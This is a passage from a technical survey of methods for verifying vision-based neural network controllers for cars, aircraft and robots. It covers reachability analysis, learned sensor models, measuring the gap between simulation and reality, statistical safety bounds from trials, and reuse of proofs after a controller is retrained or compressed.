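Two approximations made these reachable sets larger than necessary. One loses the connection between an aircraft's position and its steering. An aircraft 2 m right of the centreline steers left harder than one at 1 m, but if both positions are in the same cell, the original method also allows the aircraft at 1 m to steer as if it were at 2 m. Cai and colleagues avoid this by *composition*, which means analysing the sensor model, the controller and the equations of motion together so that each state stays connected to its action.

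The other kind of slack comes from rounding the reachable set up to whole cells after every step. *Unrolling* joins several steps into one large network, so the software rounds only at the end. In the taxiing problem, the final reachable set contained 661 cells with the original method, 383 with composition, and 240 with composition and two-step unrolling. Unrolling raised the computing time from 51 hours to almost 4,000.

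Cai and colleagues also introduced an emergency-braking benchmark, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. One network uses a 32-by-32-pixel image to estimate the distance, and another computes the braking command from this estimate and the car's exact speed, 20 times a second. The car must stop before it reaches the vehicle. The researchers divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

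Rounding prevented the single-step method from verifying any of the 10,000 cells. A car in the slowest, most distant cell moves at most 1.5 cm per step, but that is enough to reach the neighbouring cell. The computed set must then include the whole of that cell, including its near edge, and the same thing happens at the next step. After about a hundred steps, the set reaches the obstacle. Three-step unrolling verified 2,669 cells, and simulations found crashes from 3,463 others. The remaining 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, were undecided.

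Slowing the controller to ten runs a second reduced the undecided share to 7.4%, and slowing it to five reduced the share to 3.5%, because the car moves further in each step and rounding matters less. The slower controllers also crashed from slightly more cells, 3,521 and 3,617. An engineer who lowers the control rate to obtain a proof must also lower it in the car, which makes braking slightly worse.

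### A latent for the height of the sun

GAN latents have no physical meaning, so an engineer can't tell whether a proof that covers all values between −0.8 and 0.8 covers low sun. Akinwande and colleagues replaced them with measured quantities. They recorded 240 approaches (13,056 images) in CARLA, each with the sun at a fixed altitude between 0 and 90 degrees. Their sensor model, which they call a *stochastic world model*, learns to reproduce each image from the state and the sun's altitude. A proof over the full range of this latent therefore covers every altitude from the horizon to directly overhead, to the extent that the model reproduces the images correctly.

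The state determines the layout of the generated scene. The latent only rescales and shifts whole channels of the image and of the layer before it, which changes the scene's appearance but mostly preserves its geometry. The model has 28,591 parameters, trains in about 30 seconds, and uses operations that verification software can bound well. The GAN that Cai and colleagues used for colour images has 3.86 million parameters, and its verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 graphics processor.

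The verification procedure starts with falsification, because finding crashes takes little computation. The software simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latents from each cell.

Forward analysis then checks the cells without a confirmed crash. At each step, it bounds the images the sensor model can generate, the braking commands they can cause, and the resulting distances and speeds. A cell is safe if the car is certain to stop before the lower bound on distance reaches zero. If the bounds are too loose, the software tightens them and divides the cell into up to 36 parts, all of which must pass.

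Symbolic analysis unrolls several steps at once for the parts that still fail, as Cai and colleagues did. Finally, backward analysis checks whether any state in the forward set at some intermediate step could still lead to a collision in the remaining time. If none could, the car cannot crash. Stopping the forward sets partway limits their slack and makes a proof much easier.

| Sensor model and method | Verified safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
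|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, GAN: Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey images, same GAN: Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour images, world model: Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Akinwande and colleagues resolved the whole grey benchmark and 82% of the colour version, for which nobody had previously reported results at this control rate. A cell is resolved once the software has determined whether it is safe or unsafe. On the grey benchmark, the software proved 65% of the cells safe and found crashes from the other 35%. On the colour version, 47% are safe and 35% unsafe. The researchers have not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells, and estimate that finishing the benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

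The car's braking limit explains most of the unsafe share. Full braking in the benchmark gives a deceleration of 7.93 m/s², so a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop. By this calculation, about 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain a state from which even immediate full braking would not prevent a crash. Only around 150 of the unsafe cells on the grey benchmark are therefore due to the controller. A single crash marks a whole cell as unsafe, so some unsafe cells also contain safe states.

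Backward analysis accounts for most of the progress. On the grey benchmark it verified 3,774 cells, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues had verified. On the colour version it verified 4,216 of the 4,677 cells. Symbolic analysis verified three cells on the grey benchmark and none on the colour one, and the researchers do not yet know why it verified so few.

Akinwande and colleagues obtained the colour result with a smaller convolutional network because the benchmark's original perception network for colour images uses attention layers, which are hard to bound. In a separate comparison with about ten GPU-hours for each network, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and only ten with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 m, less than half the convolutional network's 0.38 m. This is an important limitation,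 because if engineers deployed the more accurate network, the proof would again apply to a different controller from the one on the road.

### Sampling the starting states

Proving safety for every state in a cell takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows quickly with the number of state variables. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, reduce the computation by sampling the starting states. They draw N states at random and try to prove, for each one, that the vehicle stays safe for K steps whatever images the sensor model generates. They call the method *semi-probabilistic verification* because the result is statistical for the starting state but covers the worst case for the images. This division makes sense because engineers can often collect typical starting states from driving data, whereas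 nobody knows the true distribution of lighting and scenery.

With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new random start is safe is at least

share of sampled starts verified − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts. At 95% confidence, the formula subtracts three percentage points from the observed success rate, so even a perfect result guarantees only 97%. That is unnecessarily pessimistic when there are no failures. A simpler rule for that case bounds the failure rate at three divided by the number of runs, which guarantees a success rate of about 99.85%.

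The theorem also assumes that the sensor model is accurate, meaning that every real image, in every state and environment, lies within a distance ε of some image the model can generate for that state. The software then adds ε to the bounds on the generated images. Any proof that uses a learned sensor model needs an assumption like this to apply to a real camera. But Ma and colleagues give no measured value for ε, and say only that the assumption requires enough training data and a sufficiently rich model.

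They tested the method on a taxiing aircraft in a flight simulator, on lane following in CARLA, and on a tenth-scale car in a miniature city. Each simulated task used 20,000 images labelled with the state. For the physical car, they adapted the CARLA sensor model with 400 real images they labelled by hand. All three sensor models have ten latents and generate greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

Ma and colleagues also trained the controllers to be easier to verify, by penalising loose bounds on the vehicle's position and concentrating on starting states that were hard to prove safe. In all three settings, these controllers had considerably higher guaranteed safety probabilities than those from three existing training methods. They generally drove about as well as controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

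### Bounding images without learning them

In simple scenes, engineers can derive the images from geometry instead of using a learned sensor model. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides the scene into parts that move separately. For a cart that balances a pole, these are the cart and the pole, in front of a fixed background. The state determines how far each part has shifted or turned.

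If the pole's angle is between 2 and 3 degrees, a pixel near the pole's edge may show either the pole or the background. The software computes a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, each a linear function of the angle. These functions preserve some of the relationships between pixels, such as one side of the pole getting darker as the other gets lighter. It then combines the parts into a full image, accounting for which part is in front, and passes the image bounds through the controller and the equations of motion.

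The researchers tested the method on a pendulum, a cart-pole, and Acrobot, a two-link robot arm. The controllers used colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At the largest size, bounding the images took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart-pole, and 26.2 for Acrobot. The reachable sets were useful for several steps ahead but became looser over time. They also tended to be looser at higher resolutions, but each resolution had its own controller, so image size may not be the only cause.

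These bounds contain every image that the drawing rules can produce, whereas a learned model cannot be guaranteed to cover every image a camera can produce. But someone must supply the drawing rules, and a street with trees, shadows and pedestrians is hard to divide into rigid flat shapes. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) applies a related idea to more realistic scenes, which software reconstructs from photographs as a large collection of blurred blobs. It bounds all the images a camera could take over a continuous range of positions and angles. However, the bounds can become far too wide when the front-to-back order of the blobs is uncertain.

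### From generated images to a real camera

A proof with a learned sensor model holds only for images the model can generate, so its value depends on how closely those images match the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues measured this on 2,487 simulated images from approaches they had not used for training. The world model's root mean square error was 0.118, about 12% of the full brightness range, and its structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, was 0.82. The older GAN scored 0.191 and 0.49. The world model's real advantage is probably smaller, because the test images came from the same set of recordings as its training images, while the GAN's training data are unpublished.

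A controller can act differently on similar images. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) used a sensor model without latents, which generates one image for each state. On the mountain car, its mean squared image error was one-twentieth of a GAN's. Yet the car's path with the generated images differed from its path with the original simulator's images by 3.05% of the state range, only slightly less than the GAN's 3.52%. The researchers then added a training penalty for any difference between the controller's actions on the generated and original images. The path error fell to 0.07%, although the images became slightly less accurate.

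Engineers should therefore measure the error in the action as well as in the image. But if the penalty is too strong, the sensor model becomes fitted to one controller instead of imitating the camera, so it may be wrong for the next version of that controller.

Removing the latents also made verification much easier. With the same software, the GAN gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times wider. But a model that generates one image per state cannot represent changes in light or weather, so a proof based on it does not cover them. Geng and colleagues state that their proofs apply only to the loop with the sensor model. A statistical bound on how far this loop diverges from the one with the actual sensor, like the conformal bounds between teacher and student, could connect the two, but they leave this to future work.

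The only latent variable in the colour benchmark is the sun's altitude in one simulated town, so the proof does not cover fog, rain, night or a dirty lens. These omissions matter because the car that Miao and colleagues tested in CARLA, without correction, failed in every scenario with rain, fog or darkness.

The range for the grey benchmark is far narrower. Cai and colleagues say the GAN's four latents follow a standard normal distribution, but they verified the system only for values between −0.01 and 0.01. The chance that four randomly drawn latents all fall in that range is about four in a billion. Akinwande and colleagues used the same GAN and the same range, so their complete result covers almost no variation between images taken at the same distance. It is an impressive advance in verification software, but very weak evidence of safety under changes in light or weather.

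The sun's altitude stayed fixed during each recorded approach, but the verification procedure allows a different altitude at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to directly overhead within 50 ms. The positive results still hold, because the proof covers constant altitudes too. But a cell marked as unsafe may lead to a crash only when the altitude changes in such physically impossible ways.

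The problem would be worse for students with a memory, which could receive several recent images with contradictory lighting. Engineers could avoid it by treating the sun's altitude as a state variable that never changes. They would then have to divide the range of altitudes into cells as well, which would take more computation.

**Simulated and real images.** Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their sensor model only on simulated images, and they note that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces. A model of a real camera would need real images labelled with accurate states. There are 400 such images for the tenth-scale car, far too few to represent the light and weather on public roads.

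Crashes found with a sensor model are useful even if the model is imperfect. Engineers can replay the same starting state and sun altitude in the original simulator or on a test track, and they lose only time if the crash was a false alarm. They cannot check a proof of safety in the same way, because a few successful runs would not show that the sensor model covers every image the camera might produce.

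Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to check whether a proof still applies in a new environment. They model the errors in the perception network's state estimates, so they do not need to generate images. They use recorded runs to estimate a range for the probability of each error, then compute the lowest probability of safe operation that these ranges allow. Engineers then record runs in the new environment and calculate how likely the error probabilities there are to lie within the original ranges.

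The result gives both the confidence that the model still applies, such as 90%, and the minimum chance of a safe run if it does, such as 99%. In tests on a simulated path-following task and the mountain car, the check reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. Low confidence means that the earlier proof provides little evidence about safety in the new environment, not that the vehicle is unsafe there. The check needs the true state during each new run, which is easy to record in a simulator but requires separate measuring equipment on a real vehicle.

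## Measuring the gap between the simulator and the real system

Most of the bounds and proofs so far compare two controllers, or two sources of images, inside one simulator. If the simulated brakes work better than the real car's, a student that copies its teacher perfectly can still crash.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues) divides the simulation gap into dynamics, perception and the configuration of the environment. A gap in any of the three can make the braking rule fail. The dynamics differ if the real brakes are weaker than the proof assumed. Perception differs if the real camera overestimates distances in low sun and the simulated camera does not. The environment's configuration differs if every simulated obstacle stands still on a level road and a real one rolls backwards down a hill.

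The range of situations covers which starting states, obstacles and weather occur, and how often. The sensor models in the previous section address only the sensing gap. Comparing success rates, as was done for the robot arm that pushed a block, mixes all three gaps, so an engineer can't tell from the result whether to fix the friction model or the camera.

### One number for the dynamics gap

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measure the dynamics gap by running the same short experiment on the robot and in the simulator. They drive the robot to a random position, record its exact state, give it a random command and record its state one model step later. They start the simulator from the same initial state and give it the same command. The distance between the two end states is one sample of the gap, and the largest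 of N samples becomes the bound.

The guarantee holds because, if a new sample exceeds some level with probability ε, the chance that all N samples fall below that level is (1 − ε)^N. So, with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the largest sample, which serves as the bound, reaches that level, and a new sample exceeds the bound with probability at most ε. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.5% with 600 samples and 3% with 100.

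The researchers applied this to small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a remotely operated test bed at Georgia Tech, and to a four-legged robot. The simulator for both was a *unicycle model*, which can only move forwards or backwards and turn. The bound for the wheeled robots was 0.198, which combines position in metres with heading in radians. This bound is loose, because in one step of 0.033 s the model can travel at most 7 mm and turn at most 0.10 radians.

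Next they added a random disturbance of up to the bound after every simulator step and looked for a controller that performed well under these disturbances. They accepted a controller when 300 random simulated runs supported a success probability of at least 99% with 95% confidence. The wheeled robots had to reach a goal among ten fixed obstacles and three other moving robots, and the four-legged robot had to pass five fixed obstacles. On hardware, without any tuning, the controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged robot.

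These are good results, but the hardware runs alone support only an upper bound on the failure rate of about 7% for the wheeled robots and 26% for the four-legged one. The 1% figure is for the widened simulator, and it applies to the robot only if the random disturbances resemble the real errors.

A simulator can cover the real system's error at each step and still miss its crashes. Suppose a simulator runs the braking example at 20 steps a second with brakes of 5 m/s², while the real brakes deliver 4.5. Each step then adds an error of 0.025 m/s to the speed, so engineers add random errors of up to 0.025 m/s in either direction to each simulated step. Over a two-second stop these random errors mostly cancel, and the stopping distance varies by only about 0.1 m. The simulated vehicle has a margin of 1 m and practically never crashes. The real vehicle's errors all go in the same direction,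 so they add up and it crashes every time. Random sampling misses this, but a reachability analysis that allowed the worst disturbance at each step would catch it.

The bound also covers only one step at a time, so it weakens over a long run, as the coverage of the taxiing robot's prediction sets does. The samples come from random positions and commands, but a working controller may spend its time in other states.

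The main limitation for sensor-based controllers is that Akella and colleagues read the robots' true states directly, so they did not measure sensing error. An earlier study by the same team, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), instead compares whole runs by a safety score, such as the smallest clearance from an obstacle. The method searches for the test with the lowest average score in simulation, and for the test where the real and simulated scores differ most on average. Subtracting this largest average difference from the lowest average simulated score gives a lower bound on the real robot's average score in its worst test.

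This comparison runs the controller in the loop, so it can include sensing errors if the robot uses its own sensors. The resulting bound applies to average performance, and individual runs may fall below it. The search also assumes that the score changes smoothly from one test to the next, and a collision caused by one missed pedestrian would violate that assumption.

### A gap that depends on state and command

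A single number has to cover the worst state and the worst command, even if the simulator is accurate almost everywhere else. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with a function γ(x, u) of the state x and the command u, with a separate function for each state variable. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects such as sensor noise and imperfect motors. For each variable, the function must satisfy

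|average next value in the simulator − next value in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

The method can't test every state, so it samples a grid of states spaced so that every state lies within a distance r of a sampled one. At each sampled state, the software runs the simulator 1,000 times for each command in a finite list and averages the results. An optimiser then fits the lowest surface of a chosen form, such as a linear function of position and speed, that lies above all the measured differences between the simulator and the real system by a small margin.

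Two corrections extend the surface to states between the samples. If the model, the simulator's average and the surface together change by at most L per unit of distance, the gap can grow by at most L·r before the next sample. The second correction, δ, covers the error from averaging a finite number of runs. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n runs differs from the true average by more than δ with probability at most the variance divided by δ²n. The final function is the fitted surface plus L·r plus δ.

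The team included randomness because their earlier method, which assumed a deterministic simulator, had failed. They had used that method to design a controller that steers a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to a target among obstacles. In 1,000 runs from the same starting point in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator, 44 ended in a collision. A controller designed with the new gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from that point.

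Those 1,000 runs are better evidence than the theorem, which has several weaknesses. One is that it bounds only the average next state. If a robot swerves half a metre left in half of its runs and half a metre right in the others, the average gap is zero, but the robot may hit something every time. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee concerns the expected trajectory and leave individual trajectories to future work.

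The stated probability of 95.95% is also doubtful. Chebyshev's inequality covers one state and command at a time, but the proof needs the bound to hold at every grid point at once. The constant L is estimated from samples and has the same weakness as the constants for the Segway's safety filter.

For the TurtleBot, the bound on each position coordinate is about 0.11 m per step and varies by less than 2% over the permitted speeds, so it is effectively constant. The robot can move at most 0.01 m in one step of 0.01 s. No controller could counteract a worst-case disturbance eleven times the robot's largest possible motion, so the absence of collisions must come from the simulator behaving much better than the bound allows.

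Sangeerth and colleagues used no hardware; they assume that the detailed simulator closely approximates reality and plan to measure the gap with real data later. Repeating the procedure on a robot would be hard, since nobody can put a real vehicle in the same state 1,000 times for every command. The method therefore extends a proof about a simple model to a better simulator, but its validity on a real vehicle is still an assumption.

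### What real trials alone can support

Engineers can avoid modelling the gap by testing the finished system. Real trials use the true dynamics and sensors in whatever situations the testers sample, and the results apply directly to the student controller.

The rule used so far, three divided by the number of failure-free runs, follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs, which is (1 − p)^n if the true failure rate is p. For p = 1% and n = 300 this chance is 4.9%, so 300 runs without a failure support a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. Supporting the same bound takes about 470 runs if one of them fails and about 630 if two fail.

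All the runs have to use the same controller. Suppose a team has ten candidate controllers that each fail in 1% of runs, tests each one 300 times and deploys one that never failed. The chance that at least one passes is about 40%, so the 95% confidence no longer applies. Akella and colleagues tried at least ten sets of controllers in their widened simulator, but they avoided this problem by checking the final ones with 20,000 simulated runs. Hardware testers can rarely run that many tests and would need a fresh set of runs for the chosen controller.

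Three hundred runs on one dry afternoon are also evidence only about dry afternoons.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Real runs are unbiased but hard to collect in large numbers. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combines them with simulated runs, which are biased but easier to collect. It applies *prediction-powered inference*, a statistical technique that uses a small set of true measurements to correct a large set of predictions.

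The testers draw a large number of settings at random, where a setting is, for example, an object and its position on the table. They simulate all of them and also run a random subset on the real robot, so each real trial has a simulated partner. The estimate of real performance is

average of all simulated scores + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 85% of all settings. In the paired settings, it succeeds in 84% and the real robot in 70%, so the correction is −14 percentage points and the estimate of the real robot's success rate is 71%. This estimate can be right on average even if the simulator is badly wrong, because the pairs measure the simulator's error.

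A confidence interval then accounts for the limited number of runs. Extra simulations reduce the uncertainty in the first average but not in the correction. The correction's uncertainty depends on the number of real trials and on how much the paired differences vary. If real and simulated scores vary equally and have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of a real score. The method therefore helps only if ρ is above about 0.5, because below that the differences vary more than the real scores do.

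Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up and places objects. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each from a single photograph. One controller had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on other objects. The other was π0, a large pretrained robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Both controllers use camera images. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

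| Controller and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller, five starting positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | about −0.05 | none |

For the tomato controller, 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulations gave a 90% confidence interval that was 0.160 wide on average, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. This reduction is modest but useful for someone comparing robot arms.

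The last two rows differ only in whether the test includes the fourth starting position, which was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality. The correlation disappeared without that position. Simulation results could distinguish the hard position from the easier ones, but could not predict which trials would go badly among the easier ones. Safety engineers need that prediction because most failures of a good controller happen in settings that look easy.

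SureSim's interval remains valid when the simulator is poor, but it does not get narrower. This is an advantage over the widened simulator, where a wrong assumption about the errors can make an unsafe controller look safe. But SureSim's validity requires all the settings to come from the same distribution. In the experiment, the extra simulated objects came from a separate digital collection, because no large set of real objects with matching digital copies exists. The researchers removed categories and shapes without a real counterpart, but the condition still held only approximately.

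The method estimates average performance, so it is poorly suited to rare failures. Even if the real and simulated outcomes agree in all sixty pairs, they could still disagree in about 5% of settings. Running more simulations would not lower that figure. Engineers would still need hundreds of real trials to support a failure rate of 1%.

SureSim measures the combined effect of the dynamics and sensing gaps on the student in the situations the testers sampled, without separating the causes. A correction measured under one set of conditions may also be wrong under another. For example, paired runs collected in a well-lit laboratory would not reveal how much performance drops after a severe change of lighting. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses paired real runs to calibrate simulated estimates, and it reports tests of how strongly controllers depend on conditions.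 On a task that required grasping a particular part of an object, the best controller succeeded in 80% of runs under normal conditions, 55% after a severe change of viewpoint and 15% after a severe change of lighting.

### Training across many simulators

Developers can also try to train a controller that tolerates the gap, without measuring it. *Domain randomisation*, common since the late 2010s, changes the simulator's friction, mass, camera angle or wall texture from one training run to the next, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of the variations. The technique can cover all three kinds of gap. Xue and colleagues used it to train their humanoid's student.

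Domain randomisation works well enough that most current projects use it, but it guarantees nothing. Training usually maximises the average reward over the variations, so a controller can score well and still crash in a few of them. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used domain randomisation to train four kinds of reinforcement-learning controller, three of which had features added to improve safety or stability. Even in simulation, the four controllers broke safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of runs on a cart that balances a pole, and in 5.3% to 47.6% of runs on a quadrotor.

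*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the randomised simulators but makes training pessimistic by including uncertainty about the gap in the safety constraints. Suppose the simulated brakes vary between 4 and 5.5 m/s². A controller trained for average reward may drive faster even if this causes a few collisions when the brakes are weakest. A fully pessimistic controller would leave the 12.5 m needed to stop with the weakest brakes.

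As and colleagues prove safety guarantees for their method and report that it stayed safe and performed well on two real robotic platforms. But a guarantee based on uncertainty about the gap depends on an adequate estimate of that uncertainty. On a wet road where the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 14.3 m to stop, so an allowance based on 4 m/s² is too small.

Widening the range until it covers everything creates other problems. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, note that aggressive randomisation can make training unstable and that worst-case methods can make controllers too cautious. The information gap also returns, because friction or brake strength is now the part of the state that the controller cannot observe. Han and Feng prove that a controller that cannot tell two environments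 apart cannot act optimally in both if they require different actions.

The controller therefore estimates the environment from its recent experience. It starts cautiously after deployment and accepts more risk as the estimate improves. Its behaviour on the first day differs from its behaviour a week later, so engineers need validation evidence for both.

### A laboratory stage

Carmakers test on a closed track before they use public roads. Hsu and colleagues turn this practice into a training method with a statistical guarantee. Their robot trains first in a wide variety of simulated rooms, then in a "Lab", a set of environments drawn from the same distribution as those where it will work. Finally, it moves to real rooms it has never been in.

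The robot has two controllers, both using camera images. One steers it toward the goal and the other steers it away from obstacles. A network predicts how close the robot will come to an obstacle if it takes the proposed action and then acts as safely as possible. If the predicted distance is too small, the second controller takes over.

The guarantee uses *PAC-Bayes theory*, which bounds how much worse a learned system can perform on new cases than on its training cases. It applies to a probability distribution over controllers, from which the robot draws one at random for each run. Let P₀ be the distribution after the first stage and P the distribution after the Lab. With confidence 1 − δ,

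safe share in new rooms ≥ safe share in the Lab − √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N))

Here N is the number of Lab environments, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far training in the Lab has moved P from P₀. The penalty for large changes prevents the controllers from memorising the Lab rooms.

At 99% confidence and with no change from P₀, the formula subtracts 6.6 percentage points for 1,000 Lab environments and 19.5 for 100. Hsu and colleagues use a slightly tighter version, but they still estimate that a useful bound requires at least a few hundred environments.

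In realistic room layouts, the guaranteed share of runs without a collision was 70.8%, and the measured share in new simulated rooms was 79.4%. A four-legged robot with a front camera then made three runs in each of ten places in a university building and avoided collisions in 26 of the 30 (86.7%). An earlier PAC-Bayes method without the protective controller had a guarantee of 30.4% and avoided collisions in 43.3% of its real runs.

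Few camera-based controllers have such a guarantee and exceed it on hardware. But a bound of 70.8% allows a collision in nearly three runs out of ten, which is too many for a machine that could hurt people. Thirty runs in ten places are also too few to confirm the bound firmly. Even if all 30 were independent, they would be consistent with a true collision-free share as low as 69%.

The main assumption is that the Lab and the real rooms come from the same distribution. In this study the Lab was a simulation built from furniture models and room layouts, so the theorem covers new rooms in that simulator. This addresses the range of situations but not the dynamics or the camera, which Hsu and colleagues matched to the real robot as well as they could. With several hundred real rooms in the Lab stage, the same formula would cover all three gaps, and they suggest that companies with large test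 facilities could do this.

### Verifying a region of starting states

Curcio and colleagues' August 2026 pipeline returns a controller together with a region of starting states in which that controller has passed a statistical test.

The first region of starting states and disturbances is small and comes from a mathematical proof for a simple linear model. Training makes random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights in the direction that improves the worst runs. The software then tests the network on new random starting states and disturbances from the region. If any run breaks a safety limit or scores too low, the software adds it to the training set and resumes training. If no run fails, the software enlarges the region in one direction and repeats the process until it can't enlarge the region in any direction.

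If the final test completes 459 runs without a failure, the formula for failure-free runs gives 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs break a safety limit or fall below the promised score. This bound applies to starting states drawn evenly from the region and disturbances drawn as in the simulation. Retraining and retesting weakens it, as choosing among ten controllers does, because each retrained network has another 1% chance of passing by luck.

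The final region was 6.14 times as large as the proven one for the cart-pole, which has four state variables, and 224 times as large for the quadrotor, which has 12. The ratios differ so much only because the quadrotor has more variables. In both cases the region became about 1.57 times as wide in each direction, on average.

Curcio and colleagues tested two versions of the controller on hardware. One was trained with noise in its readings and actions, and the other without. Both had passed the statistical test with no violations. Starting 10 cm from its target, the real cart settled after 58 steps (about 1.2 seconds) with the version trained with noise and 770 steps (about 15 seconds) with the other. With a powerful fan blowing at the quadrotor, both versions completed the course, but the controller from the linear model failed. The version trained with noise flew more smoothly and followed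 the course more closely.

The most informative result for a safety engineer comes from the first-stage controllers, which had passed the test in the small starting region. When the researchers moved the two quadrotor versions from the training simulator to a more detailed one, neither completed the course, and the version trained with noise crashed. The course may have taken the aircraft outside its small verified region, in which case the certificate was correct but did not apply there. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer and propose its size as a measure of readiness. That is plausible, but results from two machines are weak evidence for a general rule.

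The paper leaves a tighter link between the statistical test and real-world guarantees to future work. The real quadrotor also flew in an arena where motion-capture cameras measured its state, so the flights tested its dynamics but not the sensors a student would have to rely on.

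## Testing a changed controller before it replaces the validated one

A certificate or test result applies to one network with one set of weights, but engineers usually change a deployed controller before long. They retrain it after a failure, compress it to fit a cheaper onboard computer, or give it a new architecture when a better camera becomes available. Repeating the whole validation after each change is expensive, so engineers try to reuse earlier evidence and to test the new controller, the *candidate*, before it replaces the old one, the *incumbent*.

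Even a change meant to preserve a controller's behaviour can make it fail. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, compressed a small network that drives a simulated miniature car. The network turns 29 numbers, estimated mostly from camera images, into speed and steering commands. Cutting each hidden layer from 256 units to 64 removed 92% of the parameters, and the smaller network failed all five driving tasks. Training it to imitate the original network in situations from all five tasks restored its ability to complete them.

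The researchers then converted the repaired network from 32-bit to 8-bit arithmetic in two ways, and both versions failed the two tasks with a stop sign. One stopped correctly but never moved again, and the other drove through the stop line in 11 of 16 runs.

A check of how closely each version's actions matched the original controller's would have ranked the version that ran the stop line above the one that froze. It would also have rejected an 8-bit version of the full-sized network that passed every task. Each task had only eight runs, so a controller that passed all of them could still fail about 30% of the time. But the failures are clear enough to justify driving tests after every change, however minor it looks.

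### Reusing the case splits of an earlier proof

Most verification software handles networks built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The software computes bounds on the network's output for a set of inputs. These bounds are loose when a unit's input could have either sign, so the software splits the problem into two cases, one for each sign. It keeps splitting until the bounds prove the property in every case or it finds a counterexample.

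*Incremental verification* starts the proof for an updated network from the cases used in the old network's proof. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, store the tree of splits that divided the old proof into cases, delete the splits that barely tightened the bounds, and check the remaining cases on the new network. In their worked example with four ReLU units, a proof from scratch needs nine bound calculations and the incremental proof needs three. The new proof is just as strong because the software still checks every case on the new network.

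The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a factor of 43. Smaller changes generally allowed more reuse. For one digit classifier, the total time fell by a factor of 4.4 after rounding the weights to 16 bits, but by only 2.0 after rounding to 8 bits. Very easy proofs became slightly slower.

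*MUC-G4* (2025), which reuses proofs in a related way, reports a similar pattern. Rounding the weights mostly leaves the same units active, so much of the old proof still applies. Pruning can change how the units behave relative to each other, and the new search then requires more computation.

The method of Ugare and colleagues requires the old and new networks to have identical architectures. A case in the stored tree might be that the 17th unit of the second layer is active, which means nothing in a network with different layers. The method therefore can't be used to go from teacher to student, since a teacher that takes in a few hundred numbers and a student that processes images have no units in common. The teacher's proof also covers states, while the student's would have to cover images. Incremental verification becomes useful later, if engineers retrain a verified student without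 changing its architecture.

*Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to reuse part of a proof across many checks of one network. The method stores a *template*, a set of values at an intermediate layer for which the remaining layers provably give the right answer. Any later check whose values at that layer fall inside the template can stop there. Later work extended templates to rounded versions of the network.

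The savings are unreliable. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested templates on classifiers trained in different ways. On one digit classifier, templates at the usual layers matched only 0.5% of the checks, and verification took about 10% longer than without them. With automatically chosen layers, templates matched 88.7% of the checks, and verification was 17% faster than without templates. On some other networks, no choice of layers helped.

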